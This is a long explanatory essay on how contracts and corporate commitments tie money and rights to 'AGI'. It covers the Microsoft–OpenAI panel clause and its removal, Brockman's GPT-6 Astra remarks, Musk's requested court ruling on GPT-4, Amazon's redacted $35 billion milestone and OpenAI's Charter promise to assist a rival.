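*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, an article published when the companies signed, noted that they had not disclosed the panel's members or the selection method. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* added that they had not given the criteria or a definition of AGI either. The companies also did not publish the standard of proof the panel would apply. Their public statements of February and April 2026 did not provide any of these details.

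The contract did define AGI. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that on the October earnings call, Nadella doubted that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract", would come "anytime soon". The companies never announced whether this was the Charter definition, the $100 billion profit test known as sufficient AGI, both, or something new. In a podcast that Windows Central covered after the deal, however, Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that". He may have meant the industry as a whole, because OpenAI had published a definition in 2018 and had just signed a contract that contained one.

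The missing details could easily have decided the outcome. Suppose three of five experts think a system is probably AGI and the other two think it probably isn't. If a majority is enough and the experts only need to find AGI more likely than not, OpenAI wins. On the same evidence, Microsoft wins if the experts must be unanimous or if the evidence must be clear and convincing.

How the panel's members were chosen would have mattered just as much. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for OpenAI, Microsoft or their competitors, or own shares in them. In arbitration, each side commonly names one member and those two choose a third. Under that arrangement, the third member would have had the deciding vote on several billion dollars. The companies may have agreed on all this in private, but nobody outside could check whether the panel was independent.

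### From February to April 2026

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including an investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that the October terms still held. OpenAI (2026) wrote that neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether a system met it had changed.

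The statement was mostly about cloud computing. Azure kept its exclusive right to host "stateless" APIs, which remember nothing between requests. OpenAI and Amazon were evidently planning to sell AI agents that do keep a memory. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

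Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

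The announcement never mentioned AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. That reading is sound, because the main rights that had depended on AGI now either had fixed dates or were gone. The announcement left out the research methods and the limit on Microsoft's computing power, so a few of the old terms could in principle have survived. That became unlikely when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

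The table shows what a finding of AGI would have changed under each version of the agreement.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board, probably with Microsoft's consent from 2023 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Nobody |
| Microsoft's access to new models | Ends | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusivity | Ends | Ends (in any case after 2030) | Already over |
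| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not due on AGI | End (in any case after 2030) | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| OpenAI's research methods | Access to new ones probably ends | Access ends (in any case after 2030) | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Limit on computing power ends | Limit not mentioned |

### Why the companies dropped the clause

The companies said they amended the agreement for simplicity, flexibility and certainty, and didn't mention any difficulty in defining AGI. On an earnings call two days after the amendment, Nadella said he wanted a "win-win construct" in any partnership and stressed that Microsoft would have a frontier model "royalty-free" until 2032, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*.

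Certainty was worth a good deal to both sides. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft each thought there was an even chance that a panel would end $16 billion of payments. The payments would then have been either $16 billion or nothing, with an average of $8 billion, and each company would also have faced the cost of a dispute. A cap on payments can replace that gamble with a sum that both companies can put in their accounts. To set a cap, they need to agree only on an amount, which is far easier than agreeing on how to define intelligence.

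OpenAI also wanted to sell through other clouds, but Microsoft's exclusivity was an obstacle. Once Microsoft gave that up, a panel had little left to decide except the payments. OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing may also have mattered. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to explain that a large annual cost depended on how unnamed experts would apply a secret definition. Neither company has given this as a reason, but their lawyers must have considered it.

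The public arguably also lost a useful check when the clause ended. Under the October terms, outside experts would have had to examine a claim of AGI. Because a great deal of money depended on the answer, Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to point out weaknesses in OpenAI's evidence. No government provides an equivalent check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American pre-release review is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

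The loss was smaller than this suggests, because the test was never public and the companies hadn't promised to publish the panel's reasons or even its verdict. Microsoft would probably have had to tell investors if a "yes" verdict ended its exclusivity, but a "no" might have stayed secret. Even a public "yes" would have been hard to interpret without the definition, since a panel that applied the profit test would mainly have found that OpenAI could make a lot of money.

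The chief executives had also been dismissive of the concept. The Decoder noted that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a deal that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to "define what that means" when the time came. A contract that left its trigger undefined in this way would have been even harder to enforce than the AGI clause.

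The clause did at least give OpenAI executives a reason to be careful about claiming AGI. While it was in force, announcing AGI might have started a legal dispute with the company's largest partner. That risk ended with the clause in April 2026.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman did so about four months later. On 3 September 2026 he ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He suggested that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters, according to Axios. He had once expected AGI to arrive all at once, but Fortune (2026) reports that he now thought it had come piece by piece.

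A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was instead a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange in The New Stack, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his report at length. Lardinois took Brockman to mean the Microsoft agreement. That reading leaves aside the separate condition on Amazon's investment.

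Altman had been more dismissive two days earlier on the Sources podcast, where he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he replied, "I don't think it matters", though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here or at least close. Information Age, which quotes the interview, also asked Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, for his view. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term but thought it far from meaningless to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

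Some news reports made Brockman's remarks sound firmer than they were. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, and quoted the Charter definition as the goal it had reached. Constantin's headline was that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", which is a fair summary of his personal opinion but leaves out his refusal to make a formal declaration. The difference would have mattered a great deal under the October terms, because only a declaration by OpenAI could have put the question to the panel.

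Siegler called the remarks flippant and predicted that every headline would be that one quote. He also pointed out that if AGI has become a marketing term, there is no downside to using it as one. OpenAI had stayed vague about AGI while the word could cost it money, and used it freely once the word could only help sales. Both habits give outsiders little reason to trust the company's judgment about AGI.

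On 10 September, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Alan Turing's Imitation Game to modern benchmarks. Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but the foundation behind that test cautioned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

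The comparison was also incomplete. For the Imitation Game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. One of the tests on its list came from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who set ten very different tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. That threshold is easier to write into a contract than the Charter definition, though someone would still have to judge whether a system had succeeded at each task.

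### What a panel would have had to decide

No panel ever considered Astra, so any account of how one would have deliberated is inference. But if the October terms had still been in force and OpenAI had formally declared AGI after Brockman's remarks, some of the arguments would have been easy to predict.

The panel would first have had to decide which system it was judging. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society observed that the combined abilities of several systems do not necessarily belong to Astra. If the 2025 agreement kept the singular "system" of the 2019 contract, Microsoft would have objected to any evidence from a different model. OpenAI could have avoided the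 objection by declaring the internal model AGI, but then the panel would have had to examine a system that nobody outside the company could use.

The panel would then have faced the difficulty of getting from test scores to "most economically valuable work". Benchmarks mostly count the tasks a model completes, while the Charter definition requires the model to outperform people. Suppose that the panel generously treated a benchmark score as the share of desk work at which Astra beats humans, and that desk work accounts for 60% of all wages.

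| Benchmark used | Share of desk work | Share of all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 43.6% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 24.8% |

Only one of the four figures is above half, so OpenAI would have had to persuade the panel both that physical work doesn't count and that OSWorld is the better guide to desk work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The panel therefore could not have determined the answer from a test of the model.

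If the profit test had also survived, the panel would have needed financial forecasters alongside its computer scientists.

On the evidence available in September 2026, a panel that applied the Charter definition to all paid work would probably have rejected the claim. Walsh was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A panel that looked only at desk work would have found the decision much harder and might have split.

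OpenAI would have gained about four years of payments by persuading the doubters. It would also have had to explain why its chief executive had told an interviewer, two days before the launch, that a declaration of AGI had no significance.

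## Musk v. OpenAI and the request that a court rule on GPT-4

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies in a California court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. Most of the *Complaint* (2024) concerned a 2015 "Founding Agreement", under which, according to Musk, OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity and shared its technology openly. He had given OpenAI more than $44 million. He asked the court to hold OpenAI to the agreement and to make "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and therefore falls outside Microsoft's licence.

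If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to a model that it had already built into its Office software. Musk asked the judge for the same finding about other OpenAI models in development and about Q*, a secret OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, although his lawyers admitted in the same document that it was "not clear what Q* is".

### The evidence for GPT-4

Musk relied mainly on exam results and on a paper by Microsoft's own researchers. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It had also scored 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk's lawyers concluded that it reasoned better than the average human. The Microsoft paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", stated that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

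Quoting Microsoft's staff was shrewd, since Microsoft could hardly accuse them of bias against it. But the phrase "yet still incomplete" weakens Musk's argument that the trigger has been met, because an early, incomplete version of AGI may not count as AGI.

Musk's lawyers also used two definitions. They explained AGI loosely as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and they quoted the Charter definition from OpenAI's website. The exam results support the loose definition fairly well. They are weak evidence for the Charter definition, which requires high autonomy and better performance than humans at most paid work. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can run a lawsuit. On that point, the lawyers said only that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which could still be a small part of all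 work. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%, which doesn't help Musk either.

### A board that would never decide

The Microsoft contract left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had attained AGI, and Musk argued that the board couldn't be trusted to do this. The directors had fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and three of the directors who had removed him left. The new directors included Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing and that they didn't know enough about AI to recognise AGI. He called the board "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and predicted that it would keep delaying the decision, so that AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, would always be a day away.

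Part of this argument is strong. A board that stands to lose from finding that a system is AGI has a reason to delay the decision. No report of the contract mentions a deadline for considering the question, so the board could simply do nothing.

But Musk was wrong, at least in the longer run, about who would lose from a finding of AGI. It would have hurt Microsoft and helped OpenAI, and by mid-2025 OpenAI's executives were reportedly discussing an early declaration. His account was more plausible in early 2024. According to the *Complaint*, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its promised $10 billion when the board fired Altman, and OpenAI had good reason not to upset Microsoft before the rest arrived.

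### What became of the request

OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing in March 2024. Altman feared that it was a ruse to get at the company's proprietary technology, according to Fortune (2024). The suspicion had some basis, because Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that forcing OpenAI to publish its research on GPT-4 would also serve xAI's interests.

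OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI, but its easier defense was that the Founding Agreement didn't exist. Without that agreement, OpenAI had no contract with Musk to breach, and the court didn't need to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

Musk dropped the state case, as AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records, so the San Francisco court never ruled on the request. He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. In the new *Complaint* (2024), he first asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void. He now wanted a ruling on AGI only if the licence was valid, but the request covered more models: GPT-4, its successors GPT-4T and GPT-4o, and other next-generation models.

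Musk dropped the request three months later. None of the 26 counts in his *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which range from fraud to antitrust and racketeering, includes a request for a ruling on AGI. Neither does any of the 21 counts in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

| Filed | Court | Microsoft a defendant? | Ruling requested on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | California | No | GPT-4, Q* and other models in development are AGI |
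| August 2024 | Federal | No | If the licence is valid, GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and other new models are AGI |
| November 2024 | Federal | Yes | None |
| May 2025 | Federal | Yes | None |

Musk's lawyers dropped the request for a ruling on GPT-4 in the same version of the complaint that first made Microsoft a defendant. The timing is odd, because a finding of AGI would have ended Microsoft's licence to GPT-4, and a judge could have made that finding more easily with Microsoft as a party to the case. The most likely explanation is that the request was no longer worth the effort. Emails could prove what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk, but proving that GPT-4 was AGI would have taken a long contest between experts. GPT-4 was also 20 months old by then, and OpenAI had released better models.

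Musk also changed his explanation of Altman's firing. In February 2024 he alleged that the board had fired Altman partly because of a breakthrough in reaching AGI. In November he attributed the firing to Altman's alleged lies to the board and alleged conflicts of interest.

### The 2026 trial

In May 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Both sides agreed that no single document contained such a contract, and she did not accept that a series of emails formed one, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). Musk could still argue that the parties' conduct implied a contract. By the trial, his main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by misusing money given for a charitable purpose.

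OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so the term came up throughout the trial. But The Information reported that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. She wanted the jury to decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust. The limit was sensible because Altman and Brockman could have broken their promises to Musk whether or not any of OpenAI's models was AGI.

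On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). No court in the case decided what AGI is. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and she thought the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

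The three-year deadline might not have barred the original request. Musk's complaint about OpenAI's turn toward profit went back years, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than a year before he first sued. A claim that arose from the licensing of GPT-4 would have been well within the deadline.

### Whether Musk could ask

No judge reached the GPT-4 question, so any account of how a court would have handled it is an inference from general principles of American law. Musk's first problem would have been standing, the requirement that a person who sues has a sufficient legal stake in the outcome.

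Musk was not a party to the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that outsider. For example, if a couple hire a builder to put up a house for their daughter, the daughter may be able to sue over a leaking roof, but a neighbour who dislikes the house can't sue. Musk could have argued that OpenAI excluded AGI from the licence for the benefit of humanity, which includes him. But that argument would give everyone the same right to sue, and courts are reluctant to read a commercial contract that way.

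His better argument was that he was enforcing his own agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI had promised him not to hand AGI to a profit-seeking company, he needed to prove that GPT-4 was AGI to show that it had broken that promise. But the Founding Agreement, as Musk described it, didn't define AGI. A judge might have given the term its loose, everyday meaning in that agreement and the much stricter Charter meaning in the Microsoft contract. GPT-4 could then have been AGI under Musk's agreement but not under Microsoft's, and Musk could have won on this point without affecting Microsoft's licence.

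A federal court also requires a real dispute whose resolution would help the person suing. In August 2024 Musk's lawyers asserted that there was an "actual and justiciable controversy" about whether the models were AGI. But a ruling that GPT-4 was outside the licence would, by itself, have returned the model to OpenAI and given Musk nothing. He would have benefited if the court had also ordered OpenAI to publish its technology, but he needed the disputed Founding Agreement to get that order.

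Another obstacle was that Microsoft wasn't a party to the case. Courts are generally unwilling to limit a company's contract rights in a case where it can't defend them, and a judgment usually binds only the parties. If Musk had won in 2024, OpenAI could have faced a court order treating GPT-4 as AGI while Microsoft still insisted on its licence.

OpenAI itself would not have had this difficulty, because it signed the contract. People connected with a company can sometimes sue on its behalf when its directors won't (a derivative suit). In November 2024 Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, brought such claims, but didn't ask for a ruling on AGI. Their lawyers removed the claims from the May 2025 version of the complaint after the judge's ruling.

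### How a judge could have decided

If Musk had overcome these obstacles, a judge deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI would have started with the words of the contract, which Musk's lawyers had apparently not seen when they sued. They referred to a licence of September 2020, but the companies had added the profit test in 2023. If GPT-4 also had to pass that test, its exam results would have been irrelevant.

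A judge can also look at how the parties behaved, and courts give such conduct a lot of weight because the people who signed a contract usually know what they meant. OpenAI supplied GPT-4 to Microsoft, and Microsoft sold products based on it, so both evidently thought the licence covered it. Musk could have answered that both companies were making money from the arrangement and had no reason to question it. That is a fair reply if OpenAI's directors were neglecting their duty to the nonprofit, but it doesn't change what the two companies intended the licence to mean.

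Experts for each side would then have testified. Musk's might have argued that a model able to pass exams in so many subjects is general by any ordinary standard. OpenAI's would have replied that GPT-4 couldn't do a lawyer's job for a week without supervision. The judge wouldn't have needed to resolve the scientific question, because Musk had the burden of proof and would have lost if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

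The largest question was whether the judge should rule on GPT-4 at all. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI's board would decide whether a system was AGI, and a court normally respects such a choice. It reviews only whether the board acted honestly and within the contract. Under the business judgment rule, American courts also presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information.

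The choice between the two approaches could easily have determined the result. Suppose the judge heard the experts and thought it 55% likely that GPT-4 met the definition. A judge deciding afresh would have ruled for Musk, who only had to show that his claim was more likely true than not. A judge reviewing a board's decision that GPT-4 was not AGI would have asked whether honest directors could have reached that decision. With the evidence so close, they plainly could have, so OpenAI would have won.

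The attack on the board mattered so much to Musk's case because the presumption in favour of directors weakens if most of them have a personal stake in the outcome. Musk would have needed evidence about each director, and Microsoft's observer would have counted for little because observers don't vote. Altman's role in choosing the new members was a better argument, though chief executives often help choose directors, and courts don't assume that those directors will do whatever the chief executive wants. The presumption that directors were adequately informed was easier to challenge, because the earlier board had known so little about the company's products.

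Musk also did not point to any board decision about GPT-4, and without one a court has little to review. He could have made a narrower request, that the court order the board to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI by a certain date, on proper evidence and without the votes of any director who had ties to Microsoft. A judge persuaded that the board was avoiding the question could have granted this without defining AGI, and Musk could then have challenged the decision if the directors got it badly wrong.

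## Amazon's $35 billion condition for investing in OpenAI

In February 2026, while its AGI clause with Microsoft was still in force, OpenAI signed a contract with Amazon that may have contained another one. If it did, reaching AGI would have brought OpenAI money instead of ending a licence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Two days earlier, reporters had written that reaching AGI could be one of the conditions. Amazon filed the contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but redacted the definition that would have shown whether the reporters were right.

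### The terms of the letter

The contract is a 15-page letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026). In it, Amazon agrees to buy 50,895,254 more OpenAI shares at about $688 each, the price it was paying for its first $15 billion of shares. Before any stock market listing, Amazon could buy some or all of these additional shares at any time by giving notice.

Two events would force Amazon to buy every share it hadn't yet bought. The first was a public listing. OpenAI had to tell Amazon if it planned to go public. Amazon then had four weeks to buy, or until five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public), whichever was later. The second was a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is replaced by three asterisks in the published copy. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business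 days of this event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) also summarises the letter, describing the hidden event only as "OpenAI meeting specified milestones". The summary doesn't mention AGI.

Apart from the missing definition, the letter is a far more complete trigger than OpenAI's Charter or, as far as anyone has reported, the 2019 contract with Microsoft. Once triggered, it requires Amazon to buy a known number of shares at a known price. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028. The Delaware Court of Chancery hears disputes without a jury and can order Amazon to buy the shares as well as award damages. Because courts sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, the companies agreed that a court should treat them as joint authors.

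OpenAI would have decided first whether the event had happened, since it had to notify Amazon. The published terms include no expert panel and give Amazon no right to approve the finding. The redacted definition may well include such a check, because Amazon's lawyers are unlikely to have let OpenAI call for $35 billion on its word alone.

Besides the milestone, Amazon redacted what counts as a "Specified Event," which affected its duty to buy. The published parts show that this event could begin and later end, and that the commitment would lapse if the event began before a listing and was still unresolved a year after it. This sounds like a lawsuit, possibly with Microsoft, which was reportedly considering legal action over the Amazon deal, but other events would also fit the description. The commitment would also end if the companies terminated their collaboration agreement, which they haven't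 published. As GeekWire pointed out, outsiders couldn't know what might cancel the investment.

Amazon said it made the redactions because the information was "not material". That phrase is standard wording for redacted contracts, and the $35 billion that the definition could force Amazon to spend within days was a little over 1% of its market value. The phrase is therefore not evidence for or against the milestone being AGI.

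### When the milestone would have mattered

The letter fixed the share price, so the obligation to buy mattered most if OpenAI's value fell after the deal. If the value rose by 20%, Amazon could pay $35 billion for shares worth $42 billion, and would probably buy without being required to. If the value fell by 40%, the same shares would be worth $21 billion. Amazon would lose $14 billion by buying them, so it would have a strong reason to dispute that the milestone had been met.

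If OpenAI built a system that almost everyone recognised as AGI, its shares would presumably become much more valuable, and Amazon would be glad to buy them at the old price. Amazon might have preferred to wait until 2028 to pay, so the milestone could still have brought OpenAI the money sooner. But an AGI trigger would have caused a serious dispute mainly if OpenAI claimed the milestone and investors weren't convinced. Under its own contract with OpenAI, by contrast, Microsoft had the most to fear from a convincing claim, because it stood to lose the models that had convinced everyone.

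### Where the AGI reports came from

Unnamed sources first claimed that the milestone was AGI, before there was a signed contract. On 25 February, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes (2026) reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, for The Information, that the investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI, which they called a "loosely defined milestone". Sharma relayed the story for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, which said the companies were still negotiating the terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

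The sources were right about nearly everything that outsiders could later check. The signed deal had the $15 billion and $35 billion instalments they described, with a listing as one of the two triggers, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia each put in the reported $30 billion. People who knew that much had probably seen a draft or talked to someone who had. Their accuracy is a good reason to believe that the draft contained a milestone the negotiators called AGI, but it is weaker evidence about the final wording, which the companies could have changed in two days.

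Later reports from outlets with their own sources also suggest that the condition is technological. On 1 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) still described the $35 billion as contingent on a listing or a "technological milestone". The Financial Times also reported a technological condition, which one account of its reporting describes as AGI and another as a major AI breakthrough. A milestone based on revenue or cloud spending would be hard to reconcile with these reports.

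The milestone was probably technological, and people close to the deal probably called it AGI, but what it required is unclear. "AGI milestone" might be shorthand for the Charter definition, a score on a list of benchmarks, or a product that can do a certain job. The companies promised the money "in the coming months", which suggests that they weren't counting on something as demanding as the Charter definition, though they may have expected a listing first. After Microsoft's experience, Amazon's lawyers would surely have pressed for something easier to measure.

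### Altman's denial

Altman is often cited as having denied the AGI reports. He made the remark on 27 February, the day the companies signed, in a joint CNBC interview with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. GeekWire quoted Altman as saying, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

But the remark covers only deals that stop at AGI, such as the Microsoft contract. Under the reported condition in the Amazon deal, AGI would instead have released $35 billion. Altman's statement could therefore be true even if the Amazon letter contained an AGI milestone.

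Altman may have meant to reject AGI terms in general and chosen his words loosely on live television. GeekWire doesn't give the question he was answering, which might have shown what he meant. His remark is weak evidence against the reports, because if they were wrong, he could have said plainly that the $35 billion had nothing to do with AGI.

Commentators went further than this evidence allows, in both directions. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), a post by a financial data company, cited the Financial Times for the claim that the milestone was AGI. It treated that claim as settled and concluded that OpenAI had to list its shares or achieve AGI ("good luck defining that") to collect the full $50 billion.

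Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice* made the opposite mistake. This technology news digest said that the AGI story came from outlets guessing at the redacted words and that Altman had denied it outright. The first claim is wrong because The Information published its story two days before the redacted filing appeared. The second misreads Altman's remark, which was about deals that AGI would end, not a deal in which it would trigger a payment. Tom's Hardware was more careful in its report on the signed deal, attributing the AGI condition to The Information's sources and writing only that the terms "may" require it.

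### How Amazon paid

Amazon paid the first $15 billion by the end of March. In its next quarterly report, on 30 April, Amazon (2026) described the other $35 billion as a commitment it had not yet met. On 31 July, it disclosed that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public. The Information noted at the time that Amazon didn't explain why it had paid.

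The July filing therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI had met the milestone. Amazon could buy the shares at any time, so it could have paid even if OpenAI had met no milestone. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) observed that Amazon hadn't disclosed "which milestones released the money", wording that implies at least one did.

The terms of the letter suggest that Amazon's $13.7 billion purchase was voluntary. A Mandatory Funding Event would have forced Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, while a voluntary purchase could cover any number of them. Amazon bought only about two-fifths of them in the second quarter. However, a forced purchase could also have come in parts if the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares at first, for example because a regulator hadn't yet approved the rest.

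It is harder to tell from the filing alone why Amazon invested the final $21.3 billion. Amazon bought every remaining share, as it would have done if it had received a notice from OpenAI in July, but it might also have chosen to do so without one.

The Financial Times reported on 1 August that neither condition had been met and that Amazon had chosen to pay early, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April, which allowed OpenAI to sell more of its services through Amazon's cloud.

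The dates support this account. The contract with Microsoft changed on 27 April. In its quarterly report of 30 April, Amazon listed a $5 billion investment in Anthropic that it had made since the end of March, but no further purchase of OpenAI shares. A purchase of $13.7 billion would almost certainly have appeared there too, so Amazon probably made it in May or June, after the contract change removed the obstacle.

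Amazon also had commercial reasons to pay without waiting for a trigger. OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's $35 billion would cover almost three years of that spending, so part of the money was likely to come back as revenue. Buying early secured the shares at the February price before anything could cancel the commitment. It also got Amazon preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails. Under the letter, Amazon would have received common shares if it had bought after a listing. This advantage might not last long, because Amazon's preferred shares will convert into common ones if OpenAI goes public, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

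A voluntary payment is by far the most likely explanation, given the partial purchase, the timing and the Financial Times report. This conclusion relies on anonymous sources and inference from the contract, because neither company has publicly explained the payment.

### A trigger that outsiders couldn't see

If the Financial Times was wrong and OpenAI did notify Amazon on 1 July that it had met the milestone, the notice would have gone to Amazon's lawyers by email or courier. The published terms would not have required either company to announce it. Amazon would have bought the remaining shares about a week later and could have reported the purchase in the same words.

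Only the two companies and their successors can enforce the letter's terms, so an outsider in Musk's position couldn't have relied on it to ask a court whether OpenAI had reached the milestone.

Even a public notice would have meant little without the definition, as would a verdict from the Microsoft panel. Amazon might have chosen not to object simply because it wanted the shares anyway. The definition may have been clear to both companies or as vague as the Charter's, but it was never tested in court.

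Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger doesn't help identify the milestone either. Amazon's commitment had ended with its last payment more than a month earlier, so the remark would have been true even if the redacted words were "artificial general intelligence".

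## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. Microsoft and Amazon could each have gone to court to enforce their contracts with OpenAI, but nobody has a similar right to enforce this promise. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it does not specify who estimates the odds or how. OpenAI would presumably also judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

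### The Charter promise in late 2026

By late 2026, some prominent forecasts were near or above those odds. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts cover about thirteen months rather than two years.

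Neither forecast settles whether the trigger has been met. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is a lower standard than the Charter's, outperforming humans at most paid work. The AI Futures Project used a higher standard than the Charter's. OpenAI could choose whichever forecast suited it or make its own.

The forecasts also cover the whole field, while the promise applies to a single project. If Legg is right, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are equally likely to reach AGI first, each has about a 22% chance and OpenAI doesn't have to help anyone. A rival would need about 77% of the field's 65% chance (0.50 ÷ 0.65) to pass even odds. But if "success" doesn't have to mean being first, several rivals could pass even odds together, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to assist.

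OpenAI could also avoid the promise by claiming that it reached AGI first. The promise applies only if another project comes close to AGI "before we do", so no rival could meet the condition if OpenAI had already reached it. In September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he believed it had.

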